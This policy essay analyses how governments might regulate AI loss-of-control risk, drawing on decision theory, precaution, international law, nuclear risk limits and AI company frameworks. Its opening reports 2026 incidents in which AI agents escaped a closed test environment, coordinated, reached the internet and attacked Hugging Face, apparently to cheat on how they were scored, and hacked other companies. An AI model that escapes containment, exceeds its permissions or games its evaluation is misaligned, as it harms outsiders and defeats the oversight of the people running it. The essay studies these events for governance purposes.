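Liability and insurance are useful against a wide range of serious accidents but weak against irreversible ones. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, wants companies to pay for the damage they cause but objects to treating liability as an argument against regulation. He is right about irreversible harms, because a lawsuit comes after the damage.

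### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026 the public learned that AI agents had repeatedly entered computer systems without permission. In the most serious case, OpenAI intended the agents in an internal cybersecurity exercise to work separately in a closed environment, but they found ways to communicate, divided up the work and reached the internet. Olson (2026) recounts in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that roughly 700 of the more than 1,200 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for information about how OpenAI was scoring them.

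Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. It then gave three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research six days of access to information about the attack, and they published a 91-page report. The technology newsletter Platformer notes that no law required OpenAI to disclose so much. More cases soon emerged. McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had hacked companies and interfered with government websites without their creators' knowledge. OpenAI disclosed six more instances of worrying behaviour, set up a system for reporting them and temporarily paused some training.

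Those who trust ordinary policy can find a lot of support in this episode. The victim's own defences worked, which is an example of resilience. Outsiders investigated, and the company changed its procedures. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the FTC and several state attorneys general. Even 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that considers loss of control the world's most pressing problem, acknowledges in *'Warning shots' for AI* that the incidents did no significant damage. The attack also illustrated one danger of restricting AI. Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

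Nguyen and colleagues think words like "rogue" hide managers' decisions. Olson makes a similar point, and says OpenAI noticed warning signs months before the incident but didn't act on them. If the cause was mostly carelessness, inspections and fines might have prevented the incident, as they do in other industries.

But the same facts can support the opposite conclusion. The victim announced the attack before the developer recognised the agents as its own, and the public learned the details only because the developer chose to share them. The Institute for Security and Technology had already found in exercises in 2025 that companies' monitoring and responses lagged well behind their models' capabilities, as it recalls in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. People corrected these errors because the agents were clumsy, but more capable agents might not be.

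Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revise part of their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a company releases a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. These concessions are significant because their original argument relied on the long interval between invention and use, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need any customer to adopt them.

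They still think known methods would have prevented the attack, although controlling more capable agents will require new research. They also argue that the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, since the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

Part of the dispute is about what "loss of control" means. In *Reframing AI loss of control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who write about it rarely define control. OpenAI failed to restrain its agents for a time, but it could still shut them down, so it did not lose control in the sense used here. The attack looks like a deviation, the lowest level on Stix and colleagues' scale. The agents also need not have wanted freedom or power, because OpenAI's explanation was that they were extremely persistent and tried to cheat on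 a difficult task.

The incidents show that agents can evade restrictions, cooperate and harm outsiders while pursuing a goal nobody would have thought dangerous, but not whether people could correct a much more capable system. Even a decline in reported incidents would be ambiguous, because developers might be catching a smaller share of them. If developers caught 90 percent of incidents today and only 9 percent later, while the true number rose fivefold, the number they caught would halve.

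Both sides could have expected clumsy incidents to come first, since agents will probably be bad at hiding dangerous behaviour before they are good at it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that such behaviour will always become visible in time and that it will eventually become invisible. She might have given incidents like these a 90 percent chance if the first theory is true and an 80 percent chance if the second is. Having seen them, she should raise her confidence in the first theory only from 50 to 53 percent. She would learn more from an experiment in which one team trained a highly capable agent to conceal its actions and another team, without being told how, tried to catch it.

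## Rules for choosing without probabilities

A government may have to decide about superintelligence before there is experimental evidence and before its advisers agree on the odds. Decision science has no agreed way to analyse catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, according to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022). Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, counts runaway AI among these catastrophes and warns that ignoring them could seriously skew the result of an analysis. Some decision rules don't need probabilities, only a list of options and the possible outcomes of each.

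### One decision, three rules

Suppose a government can build a superintelligence now, delay it for safety work, or ban it permanently, but does not know whether it would be easy or hard to control. The numbers in the table are invented and rate how good each result would be. If control is hard, building now leads to a permanent loss of control. Delaying leads to a loss of 50 in that case, because the government spends years on a system it never launches.

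| Choice (illustration) | If control is easy | If control is hard | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Delay for safety work | 70 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
| Ban permanently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* credits it to the statistician Abraham Wald. The worst outcomes here are −1,000, −50 and 0, so a government that follows maximin chooses the ban.

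Minimax regret also takes missed opportunities into account. Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same circumstances. If control is easy, building now would have been best, so the regret is 30 for delaying and 100 for the ban. If control is hard, the ban would have been best, so the regret is 50 for delaying and 1,000 for building now. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is delaying, at 50.

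Comparing the options by expected value requires p, the probability that control is hard. Building now has an expected value of 100 − 1,100p, delaying has 70 − 120p, and the ban has 0. Building now is therefore best if p is below about 3 percent, delaying is best if p is between about 3 and 58 percent, and the ban is best if p is higher.

Those limits are useful even to advisers who cannot agree on p. If they all accept that p is between 5 and 50 percent, delaying is best throughout that range, and they don't need to agree on an exact figure. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this situation bounded uncertainty. In one of his examples, a regulation costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion, so regulators should adopt it even without a more precise estimate. But experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe,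 which is not quite the same thing as p, fall on both sides of the 3 percent limit.

Another rule, which economists call the principle of insufficient reason, is to treat every possibility as equally likely. With p at 50 percent, delaying is worth 10 and is the best choice. But suppose the analyst lists two different reasons control could be hard as separate possibilities with the same payoffs. Each of the three possibilities then gets a probability of one third, delaying is worth −10, and the ban is best. The best choice has changed even though nobody has learned anything about the danger, so Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, is right to call the principle arbitrary.

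Minimax regret has its own oddity, since adding an option that the government has no intention of choosing can change its choice among the others. A fourth option might be to destroy the world's most advanced chips, which yields −200 if control is easy. If control is hard, it yields 60, because it also disables some dangerous systems that already exist. The largest regret is now 110 for delaying, 100 for the ban and 300 for destroying the chips, so the government would switch from delay to the ban.

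### A catastrophe that AI would have prevented

The table assumes that a world without advanced AI is safe. Suppose instead that control is easy and that, without advanced AI, an engineered pandemic or some other catastrophe will strike.

| Choice (illustration) | Control is easy | Control is hard | Control is easy, and a world without advanced AI suffers another catastrophe | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
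| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Delay for safety work | 70 | −50 | 70 | −50 |
| Ban permanently | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

Maximin now favours delay, because the ban's worst outcome is as bad as that of building. Minimax regret still favours delay, and the ban's largest regret has risen from 100 to 1,100. The new column does not include the probability of the other catastrophe, and a pandemic with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening affects maximin as much as one with a one-in-three chance.

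The result also depends on the delay ending before the pandemic. If it might not, delaying could also lead to −1,000. All three options would then have the same worst outcome, so maximin would rank them equally.

An analyst who could include any imaginable disaster could defeat any proposal this way. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars who disagree about almost everything else in precaution agree that it is warranted only against realistic possibilities. An engineered pandemic is probably realistic enough to count, but an undetected asteroid that arrives in the next ten years and that only a superintelligence could deflect probably is not.

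### When the worst case should decide

Hardly anyone recommends maximin for every decision, since it would rule out even crossing a road. People disagree about which decisions call for it.

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, that the stakes alone mean people must never gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole". According to *Technology Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books, he reasoned that human actions now reach so far that people can hardly calculate their effects from past experience, so new principles are needed. He recommended a "heuristics of fear", in which people imagine what they could lose in order to see what they must protect.

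In the first table, Jonas's rule would forbid building now, however small p was. The word "essence" arguably extends the rule to a loss of control that people survive. The ban assumes that refusing to build puts nothing comparable at stake, which is disputed. Jonas was attacking the belief that people must improve the human lot at all costs, so a superintelligence meant to make everyone richer is the kind of gamble he had in mind. If its purpose were to prevent a pandemic from killing everyone, both building and refusing would put humanity at stake, and the rule would not choose between them. The rule also has no lower limit on probability, so Nordhaus's objection to infinite losses applies to it too.

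Stephen Gardiner, who writes on the ethics of climate change, restricts maximin much more tightly. He applies it only when people lack reliable probabilities, find the worst outcome unacceptable, and care little for what they would gain by taking the risk. He takes these conditions from the philosopher John Rawls and adds that the threat must be realistic. In an example of Gardiner's that Sunstein recounts, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would choose the second option and give up the chance of an extra $50.

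In the AI case, the dispute is mostly about the gains. Delay gives up 30 of a possible 100, while the ban gives up all 100, so Gardiner's principle supports delay more easily than the ban. Jones found that the kind of gain also matters. People for whom extra consumption quickly loses value could reasonably care little about becoming richer still, but they would accept a large risk for longer lives.

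*There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner has found the common core of precautionary thinking. It argues that the varied precautions people take in navigation match our intuitions better than his account does, and that nobody can rank those precautions from weak to strong. Even if this is right, a government could still use Gardiner's conditions as a checklist.

Henry Shue, another philosopher who works on climate change, proposes a rule that applies even when people care a lot about the gains. In *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, Shue (2015) argues that people must act promptly if the possible losses are massive, the costs of prevention are not excessive, and the danger passes a threshold of likelihood. Nobody has to put a number on that threshold, but scientists must understand the mechanism that would cause the loss and observe that the conditions for it are accumulating.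 People should then keep reducing the danger until further reductions cost too much or good evidence shows that the probability is low.

Shue argues that a probability isn't necessarily small just because it is unknown. His example is the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose collapse the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did not consider likely this century in its 2007 assessment. Research published in 2014 found that the collapse had already become irreversible, although it would probably take another 200 to 300 years. The last opportunity to prevent it had passed before most people noticed. With AI, the last opportunity to prevent a disaster might similarly come before anyone has built the dangerous system.

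The hardest part of Shue's test for AI risk to meet is the requirement that the mechanism be well understood. For climate change, physicists have known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and they can measure how much of it is in the air. For AI, researchers can describe how a misaligned system might gain power, and some of the conditions seem to be accumulating, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests. But nobody has a tested theory of when training produces a system that seeks control, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside limits to contain such a system. If the mechanism is nonetheless understood well enough, Shue's test already requires precautions, at least those whose worst drawback is a delay.

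Sunstein is more critical of the rule. In *Maximin* (2020), he called it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but thought it attractive under some conditions, for example when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. In his 2024 essay, he asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by guarding against it. Regulators can often give rough answers to both questions without probabilities.

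In the first table, delaying instead of building now improves the worst outcome by 950 and reduces the best by 30, so planning for the worst looks sensible. Banning instead of delaying improves the worst outcome by 50 and reduces the best by 70, so there is little reason to let the worst case decide. Sunstein himself stresses that eliminating the worst cases from AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. That is a good argument against a permanent ban, but a weaker one against a delay that keeps most of the gains.

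Estimates of the cost of precaution can also be wrong. In 1983 the social theorist Jon Elster recommended assuming the worst about nuclear power, provided that the alternatives had equally good best outcomes. He dismissed solar, wind and water power as "interesting side options". Sunstein remarks that two standard examples in this literature, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date. People who say a pause in AI would cost little, or that it would be ruinous, could be just as wrong.

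### A duty under international law

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protection against serious harm before it is proven. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges governments to take such precautions against existential risk from AI.

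The precautionary principle has spread beyond environmental policy. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology refer to it, and European Union courts have applied it to health and consumer safety. A World Trade Organization agreement lets members adopt provisional health measures when the evidence is insufficient.

Druzin and colleagues then turn to the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee told states to respond to reasonably foreseeable threats, even if no one dies in the end, and endorsed precaution against environmental threats to life. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, a case about climate change, the committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away. Druzin and colleagues also cite an opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that a state can be responsible when activities on its territory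 seriously harm people abroad.

From these, they conclude that a country with AI developers must assess the danger and regulate the developers by law. Human rights courts have required licensing and supervision for other dangerous activities. The duty falls on states because human rights law does not yet bind companies directly. This duty would also give foreigners a legal complaint against a government that let a developer endanger them, which few other arguments about consent offer.

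Several steps in Druzin and colleagues' argument are open to challenge, and much of the contrary authority appears in their own footnotes. In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court or tribunal had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. At least one scholar limits the principle to the environment. In a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person's life. Druzin and colleagues reply that the court has since applied the duty to potential dangers, such as a reservoir or a waste site near people's homes. But engineers know how a reservoir can drown people, so those cases do not show that a court would treat a disputed danger from superintelligence the same way.

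Druzin and colleagues would also like to require developers to prove their systems safe before marketing them. They admit that this reading of precaution lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

Even if a court accepted the whole argument, the argument would establish a duty to regulate but not what the rules should be. A government could claim to have complied by inspecting developers and making them delay a launch, or by banning superintelligence. The duty also wouldn't require a full cost-benefit analysis. The Rio Declaration refers to cost-effective measures, which means finding the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, without having to show that the safety is worth the cost.

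Druzin and colleagues cite Sunstein in support of their position. In his 2005 book, he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks without known probabilities. They represent the book fairly, but his 2024 essay is more guarded because it gives more attention to what people would lose by eliminating AI's worst cases.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision-making is a procedure for improving the list of options, whereas maximin and minimax regret are rules for choosing from a fixed list. Planners start with a policy, look for futures in which it would fail, and revise it, instead of taking the usual approach of predicting the future and then picking a policy to suit the prediction.

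The planners first agree with the people affected on what counts as success, which policies are available and which facts are unknown. They then use a model to test each policy under many combinations of assumptions about those facts, without assigning probabilities to the combinations. Next they look for common features among the cases in which a policy fails. Finally they redesign the policies to cope with such cases, choose warning signs to watch for, and repeat the exercise as they learn more.

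In a 2012 study, the US Bureau of Reclamation worked with the research organisation RAND to test the management of the Colorado River against thousands of combinations of river flow and water demand. The existing arrangements were most vulnerable when the river's average flow fell and a severe drought lasted about eight years. Planners could therefore watch the river for signs of those conditions and concentrate on measures that helped in them, without agreeing on a climate forecast.

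Related methods have spread to other decisions. One lets planners build a low dike that can be raised later, and decide in advance which sea level will trigger the work. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) cites applications to water supply and to an ageing population in the Netherlands. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites a British study that used robust decision-making to evaluate state support for nuclear power.

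Suppose a planner's only goal for superintelligence is that people stay in control. She does not know whether control is easy or hard, whether a rival country will wait or build, or whether safety tests will reveal a dangerous system or miss it. These three unknowns make eight possible futures.

| Policy (illustration) | Futures in which people keep control | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 4 of 8 | Control is hard |
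| Delay and test | 5 of 8 | Control is hard, and the rival builds or the tests miss the danger |
| Ban at home | 6 of 8 | Control is hard and the rival builds |
| Delay and test, with an agreement that stops the rival | 6 of 8 | Control is hard and the tests miss the danger |

The planner can use the right-hand column to improve her options. Both the delay and the ban at home can fail because of the rival, so she adds an agreement with the rival to the delay. This combined policy can fail only if a test fails, which is a reason to spend more on testing. An agreement combined with a ban would keep people in control in all eight futures, but it would give up the benefits in the four where control is easy. In the next round, she should consider what happens if the rival cheats.

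Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, apply the method to deciding what a government should be able to do if an AI crisis begins. They think governments rely too heavily on prediction. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting preparations made no allowance for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with Covid-19. Britain's national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those with an estimated probability below 1 in 100,000 a year.

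Mengesha and colleagues consider four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each threat, they choose scenarios to cover every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They then rate government capabilities on criteria such as whether officials could use them in time, whether anything could replace them and what side effects they would have. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. It might look for capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, or only for those that matter in the worst scenarios.

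Most of the rules ranked the capabilities similarly, with the ability to mobilise institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries near the top. A government could therefore start building those capabilities before deciding how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. It favoured the ability to contain a deployed AI system and gave almost no weight to mobilising institutions.

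These results are very provisional because Mengesha and colleagues assessed only 13 of 65 capabilities, assigned the ratings themselves and rated each capability at most twice. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a gap in any one of them would undo the response. This finding would be alarming if better data confirmed it. If each of the 12 worked 90 percent of the time (an invented figure) and they failed independently, all 12 would work only 28 percent of the time.

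That would be a reason to prefer preventing a loss of control over responding to one. Robust planning also works best when people can change course after a warning, as dike builders can. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) accordingly recommends that regulators be able to act early, expand their measures quickly and adapt as conditions change. With a superintelligence, the warning would have to come before the system is launched, while waiting still has option value.

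### Precaution in every direction

Sunstein objects in *Paralyzing Principle* that there are risks on all sides, so taking precautions against all of them would rule out every option, including doing nothing. This is a serious problem for an absolute rule such as Jonas's. If launching a superintelligence might end humanity, and a pandemic might destroy a world without one, the rule forbids both launching it and holding back.

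Rules that compare the options are less vulnerable. In the table with the other catastrophe, maximin favors delaying instead of forbidding every option, because delaying has a much better worst outcome than building or banning. Maximin gives no answer only when every option could end equally badly. The government would then need some idea of which disaster was more likely, or it could use the robust method to look for a policy that guards against both, such as delaying superintelligence while preparing for pandemics with existing tools.

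Another complaint is that precaution ignores benefits, which is true of maximin. Maximin would favour a ban even if delaying it could bring a gain of a million at the risk of losing 1. Gardiner avoids that absurdity by applying the rule only when people care little for the gains, but Sunstein worries that this makes the rule trivial. Everyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe, but real precautions cost far more. He also imagines a society with 10, 20 or 1,000 such hazards. If removing each one cost 1 percent of national income, removing a hundred would take all of it.

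Shue's version is harder to dismiss as trivial because it can require real sacrifices, as long as they are not excessive. Minimax regret also takes benefits into account, since it counts the benefits lost under a ban as regret. But a country facing many hazards would still need at least a rough sense of their likelihood to decide which ones to tackle.

The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risk is not, so governments should wait to regulate that risk until they know more. His argument has some force for systems that people can correct. For a system that they might be unable to correct, postponing regulation while development continues is itself a decision, because better knowledge could arrive too late to use.

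### Probabilities by another name

These rules may still rely on probabilities without stating them. Someone must decide which threats are realistic, and Sunstein points out that calling an outcome unrealistic is already a judgement about its probability. The payoffs also require judgement. If a wasted delay cost 150 instead of 50, the largest regret from delaying would exceed the ban's, and minimax regret would favour the ban.

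The choice of scenarios can have the same effect. The planner who counts successes in eight futures gives them equal weight, as if there were a 50 percent chance that control is hard. If she had listed three ways for control to be easy and only one for it to be hard, building now would have kept people in control in three-quarters of the futures. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios in a US government emergency-planning exercise involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist attacks. They fix the features of their own scenarios in advance so that others can see how the scenarios were selected. But when more than one scenario fits the same combination of features, they choose the more severe one, and a critic could reasonably ask for a different set.

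The economist Milton Friedman went further, arguing that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. On that view, a government that chooses the delay in the first table is acting as if the chance that control is hard were above 3 percent, and one that chooses the ban is acting as if it were above 58 percent. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, which does not show that the dogs know the odds. He is right, but the inferred figure is still worth knowing. Officials who favour a permanent ban over a delay should ask whether they could defend acting as if control were more likely than not to be hard.

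They might defend it without claiming that failure is so likely. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance is a better basis for precaution than dislike of unknown odds. Risk-avoidance means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when the odds are known. For example, a government might believe there is a 2 percent chance that control is hard, but give that possibility the weight that an expected-value calculation would give to a 5 percent chance. In the first table it would delay, although expected value at 2 percent favours building now. It could state its probability openly and defend its caution as a judgement about how much weight the worst outcome deserves.

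## Fixed limits on risk and the burden of proof

Regulators of dangerous industries try to decide how cautious to be before anyone proposes a particular project. They set a risk threshold, a level of risk above which an activity may not proceed, and require the operator to show that its plant stays below that level. Doubts about a nuclear reactor's safety therefore count against the company that wants to run it, whereas doubts about the benefits of NHTSA's braking rule counted against the rule, because the agency had to justify it.

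### Limits for nuclear power

Britain's limits grew out of a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B. In 1986 the head of the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. Until then, people had tended to leave such questions to experts. According to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), people accept a risk if they are willing to take it more or less as it is, but tolerate it if they put up with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and want it reduced further where possible.

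HSE's 2001 guide, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, applies the same idea to other industries. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now licenses British reactors, uses similar figures in its 2026 consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*.

| Risk | Intolerable above (per year) | Low enough to need little attention (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
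| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Industrial accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | No figure given |
| Nuclear accident that kills 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Costs and benefits still matter in this range, but the comparison favours safety. Above the upper limit, the project is normally unacceptable whatever its benefits.

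A fixed limit can lead to a very different answer from cost-benefit analysis. In Jones's spending model, people facing a 0.1 percent risk of extinction over the next decade should spend nothing to reduce it. That is about 1 in 10,000 a year, the most that HSE would tolerate for a member of the public. Even at that level, the operator would have to pay for every reasonable reduction. Jones's baseline risk of 1 percent over the decade is ten times the limit.

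American regulators compare a reactor's risk with the other dangers its neighbours face. Under goals the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to the average neighbour's risk of dying in an accident. If other accidents killed 1 person in 2,000 each year, a reactor could add an annual risk of 1 in 2 million. A similar goal covers cancer. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000) also describes a supporting objective that severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

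These numbers are less rigid than they look. The NRC told its staff to describe its figures as goals, not limits. Britain's figures for nuclear accidents are not legal limits either. An old plant that exceeds one may keep running for a while if its operator cannot practicably make it safer quickly but has a plan to do so later. HSE concedes that its upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better and public concern often rules out a project first. Operators feel more pressure from the duty to keep reducing risk and the need for a licence than from these numbers.

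A British nuclear operator's licence requires it to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The operator might claim that the fuel will not melt if a pump fails, argue that a second pump with its own power supply is sufficient, and cite test records as evidence. It must also identify what it does not know and compensate with cautious assumptions. For the worst releases of radiation, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wants evidence that they are physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. ONR also warns inspectors not to let an operator justify a dangerous period by pointing out that it is short or by averaging the risk over a longer period. Without a similar rule, an AI developer could make a hazardous week of testing look safe by averaging its risk over a year.

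### Igniting the atmosphere

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to consider whether it might destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If this fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread around the planet.

Hans Bethe and others soon concluded that this would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed the best-known technical report on the question, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, in August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. Even when they assumed that nitrogen was implausibly reactive, the losses were always greater, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the most dangerous temperatures. Reaching those temperatures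 would have required bombs far larger than any then planned. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The report gives a margin of safety but no probability of disaster and no limit on acceptable risk. Both of those figures come from an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. In her account, Compton had decided to stop if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculations put the chance slightly lower. Bethe later rejected the story and said that igniting the atmosphere had never been a real possibility.

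The episode is therefore weak evidence that anyone set a numerical limit beforehand. It is a better precedent for the safety case, because the physicists identified a mechanism for disaster and showed that it would fail even under assumptions that favoured it. They could do this because they understood the relevant physics fairly well, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of when a system will seek control. The episode is also a poor precedent for oversight, since the calculation was secret and nobody outside the project could check it.

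Even good physicists can leave something out of a model. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had ignored the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and killed one of the boat's crew.

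### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, ask how AI companies and regulators could use limits like those in nuclear power. They distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model, which is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a combination of the probability and severity of harm.

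Two companies might have equally capable models but create very different risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model to everyone would raise the annual chance of a deadly biological attack by 0.1 percentage points, while releasing it only to approved laboratories would raise it by 0.001 points. Both releases cross the same capability threshold, but a risk threshold of 0.01 percentage points would forbid the first and allow the second.

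Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk was acceptable and work out how a model's abilities might lead to harm. It would then estimate which abilities would push the risk above the limit without extra safeguards, and add those safeguards before a model acquired the abilities. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend treating the result as one consideration among several for now.

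A company that sets the limit before it tests a model will find it harder to decide afterwards that the risk it found is acceptable. It can also use the same limit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that it is equally strict about both. But a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. To counter this, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about different steps, so that one might estimate how often terrorists would obtain a pathogen and another how often they could release it. This would be less useful for loss of control, because the steps may not be independent, as in the earlier example of the five safeguards.

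Companies also have to choose a baseline for measuring added risk. Suppose five companies are about to release similar models that would together raise the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Each could say that its release adds almost nothing, because the other four will go ahead anyway. All five would then meet a limit on added risk without lowering the total risk.

### Rules for AI companies

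The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

A signatory to the code must say in advance how it will decide whether each risk is acceptable, normally by defining levels of capability. It may add estimates of risk. It must leave a margin for error, and it may not release or continue developing a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. Like nuclear regulation, the code puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it sets no numerical limit like Britain's 1 in 10,000. Each company proposes its own criteria and explains them to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta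 did, and comply with the law in another way.

The companies' frameworks still rely mainly on capability thresholds. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change is defensible, since a pause by one company would not stop the others. But if Bostrom is right that leads are only a few months, the exception could apply most of the time.

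A company may still release a model that crosses its highest capability threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It released the model but restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The release may have been reasonable if the restrictions work. A capability threshold shows when a company needs stronger safeguards, but not how likely those safeguards are to fail or how much failure would be tolerable.

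The same month, OpenAI issued a statement on safety cases before frontier training. Making the case before training matters because AI systems can do harm before their developers release them, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so the first version of the case would have to focus on containment, monitoring and the conditions for stopping training. ONR similarly expects an early safety case for a new reactor to consist mostly of intentions and principles, and later versions to supply the evidence. An AI developer could likewise have to make a stronger case at each stage to get permission to continue.

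### How low should the limit be?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had warned that cold weather could damage rubber seals, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls that NASA managers claimed that the risk of catastrophic failure was 1 in 100,000 per launch, while the agency's engineers thought it was about 1 in 100.

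Price, a philosopher, argues that AI should meet a much stricter standard because it might kill 8 billion people instead of seven people. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, that rate is roughly 1 in 10 million flights. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about 38,000 times higher, although it covers all AI until 2100 rather than one launch.

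Even Price's limit would allow 800 expected deaths per launch. It also needs a definition of a launch. If companies released 100 such systems a year, each with a 1-in-10-million chance of ending humanity, the risk over a century would be about 1 in 1,000.

Other ways of setting the limit give very different answers. HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public does not account for everyone dying together. If HSE's limit for accidents that kill at least 50 people were tightened in proportion to the number killed, an accident that killed 8 billion would be permitted no more than once in 800 billion years. That is hundreds of times less often than a large asteroid impact, which Ord and colleagues give an annual chance of about 1 in a billion. HSE intended the 50-death limit for places such as chemical plants and warns that it may not suit other kinds of risk.

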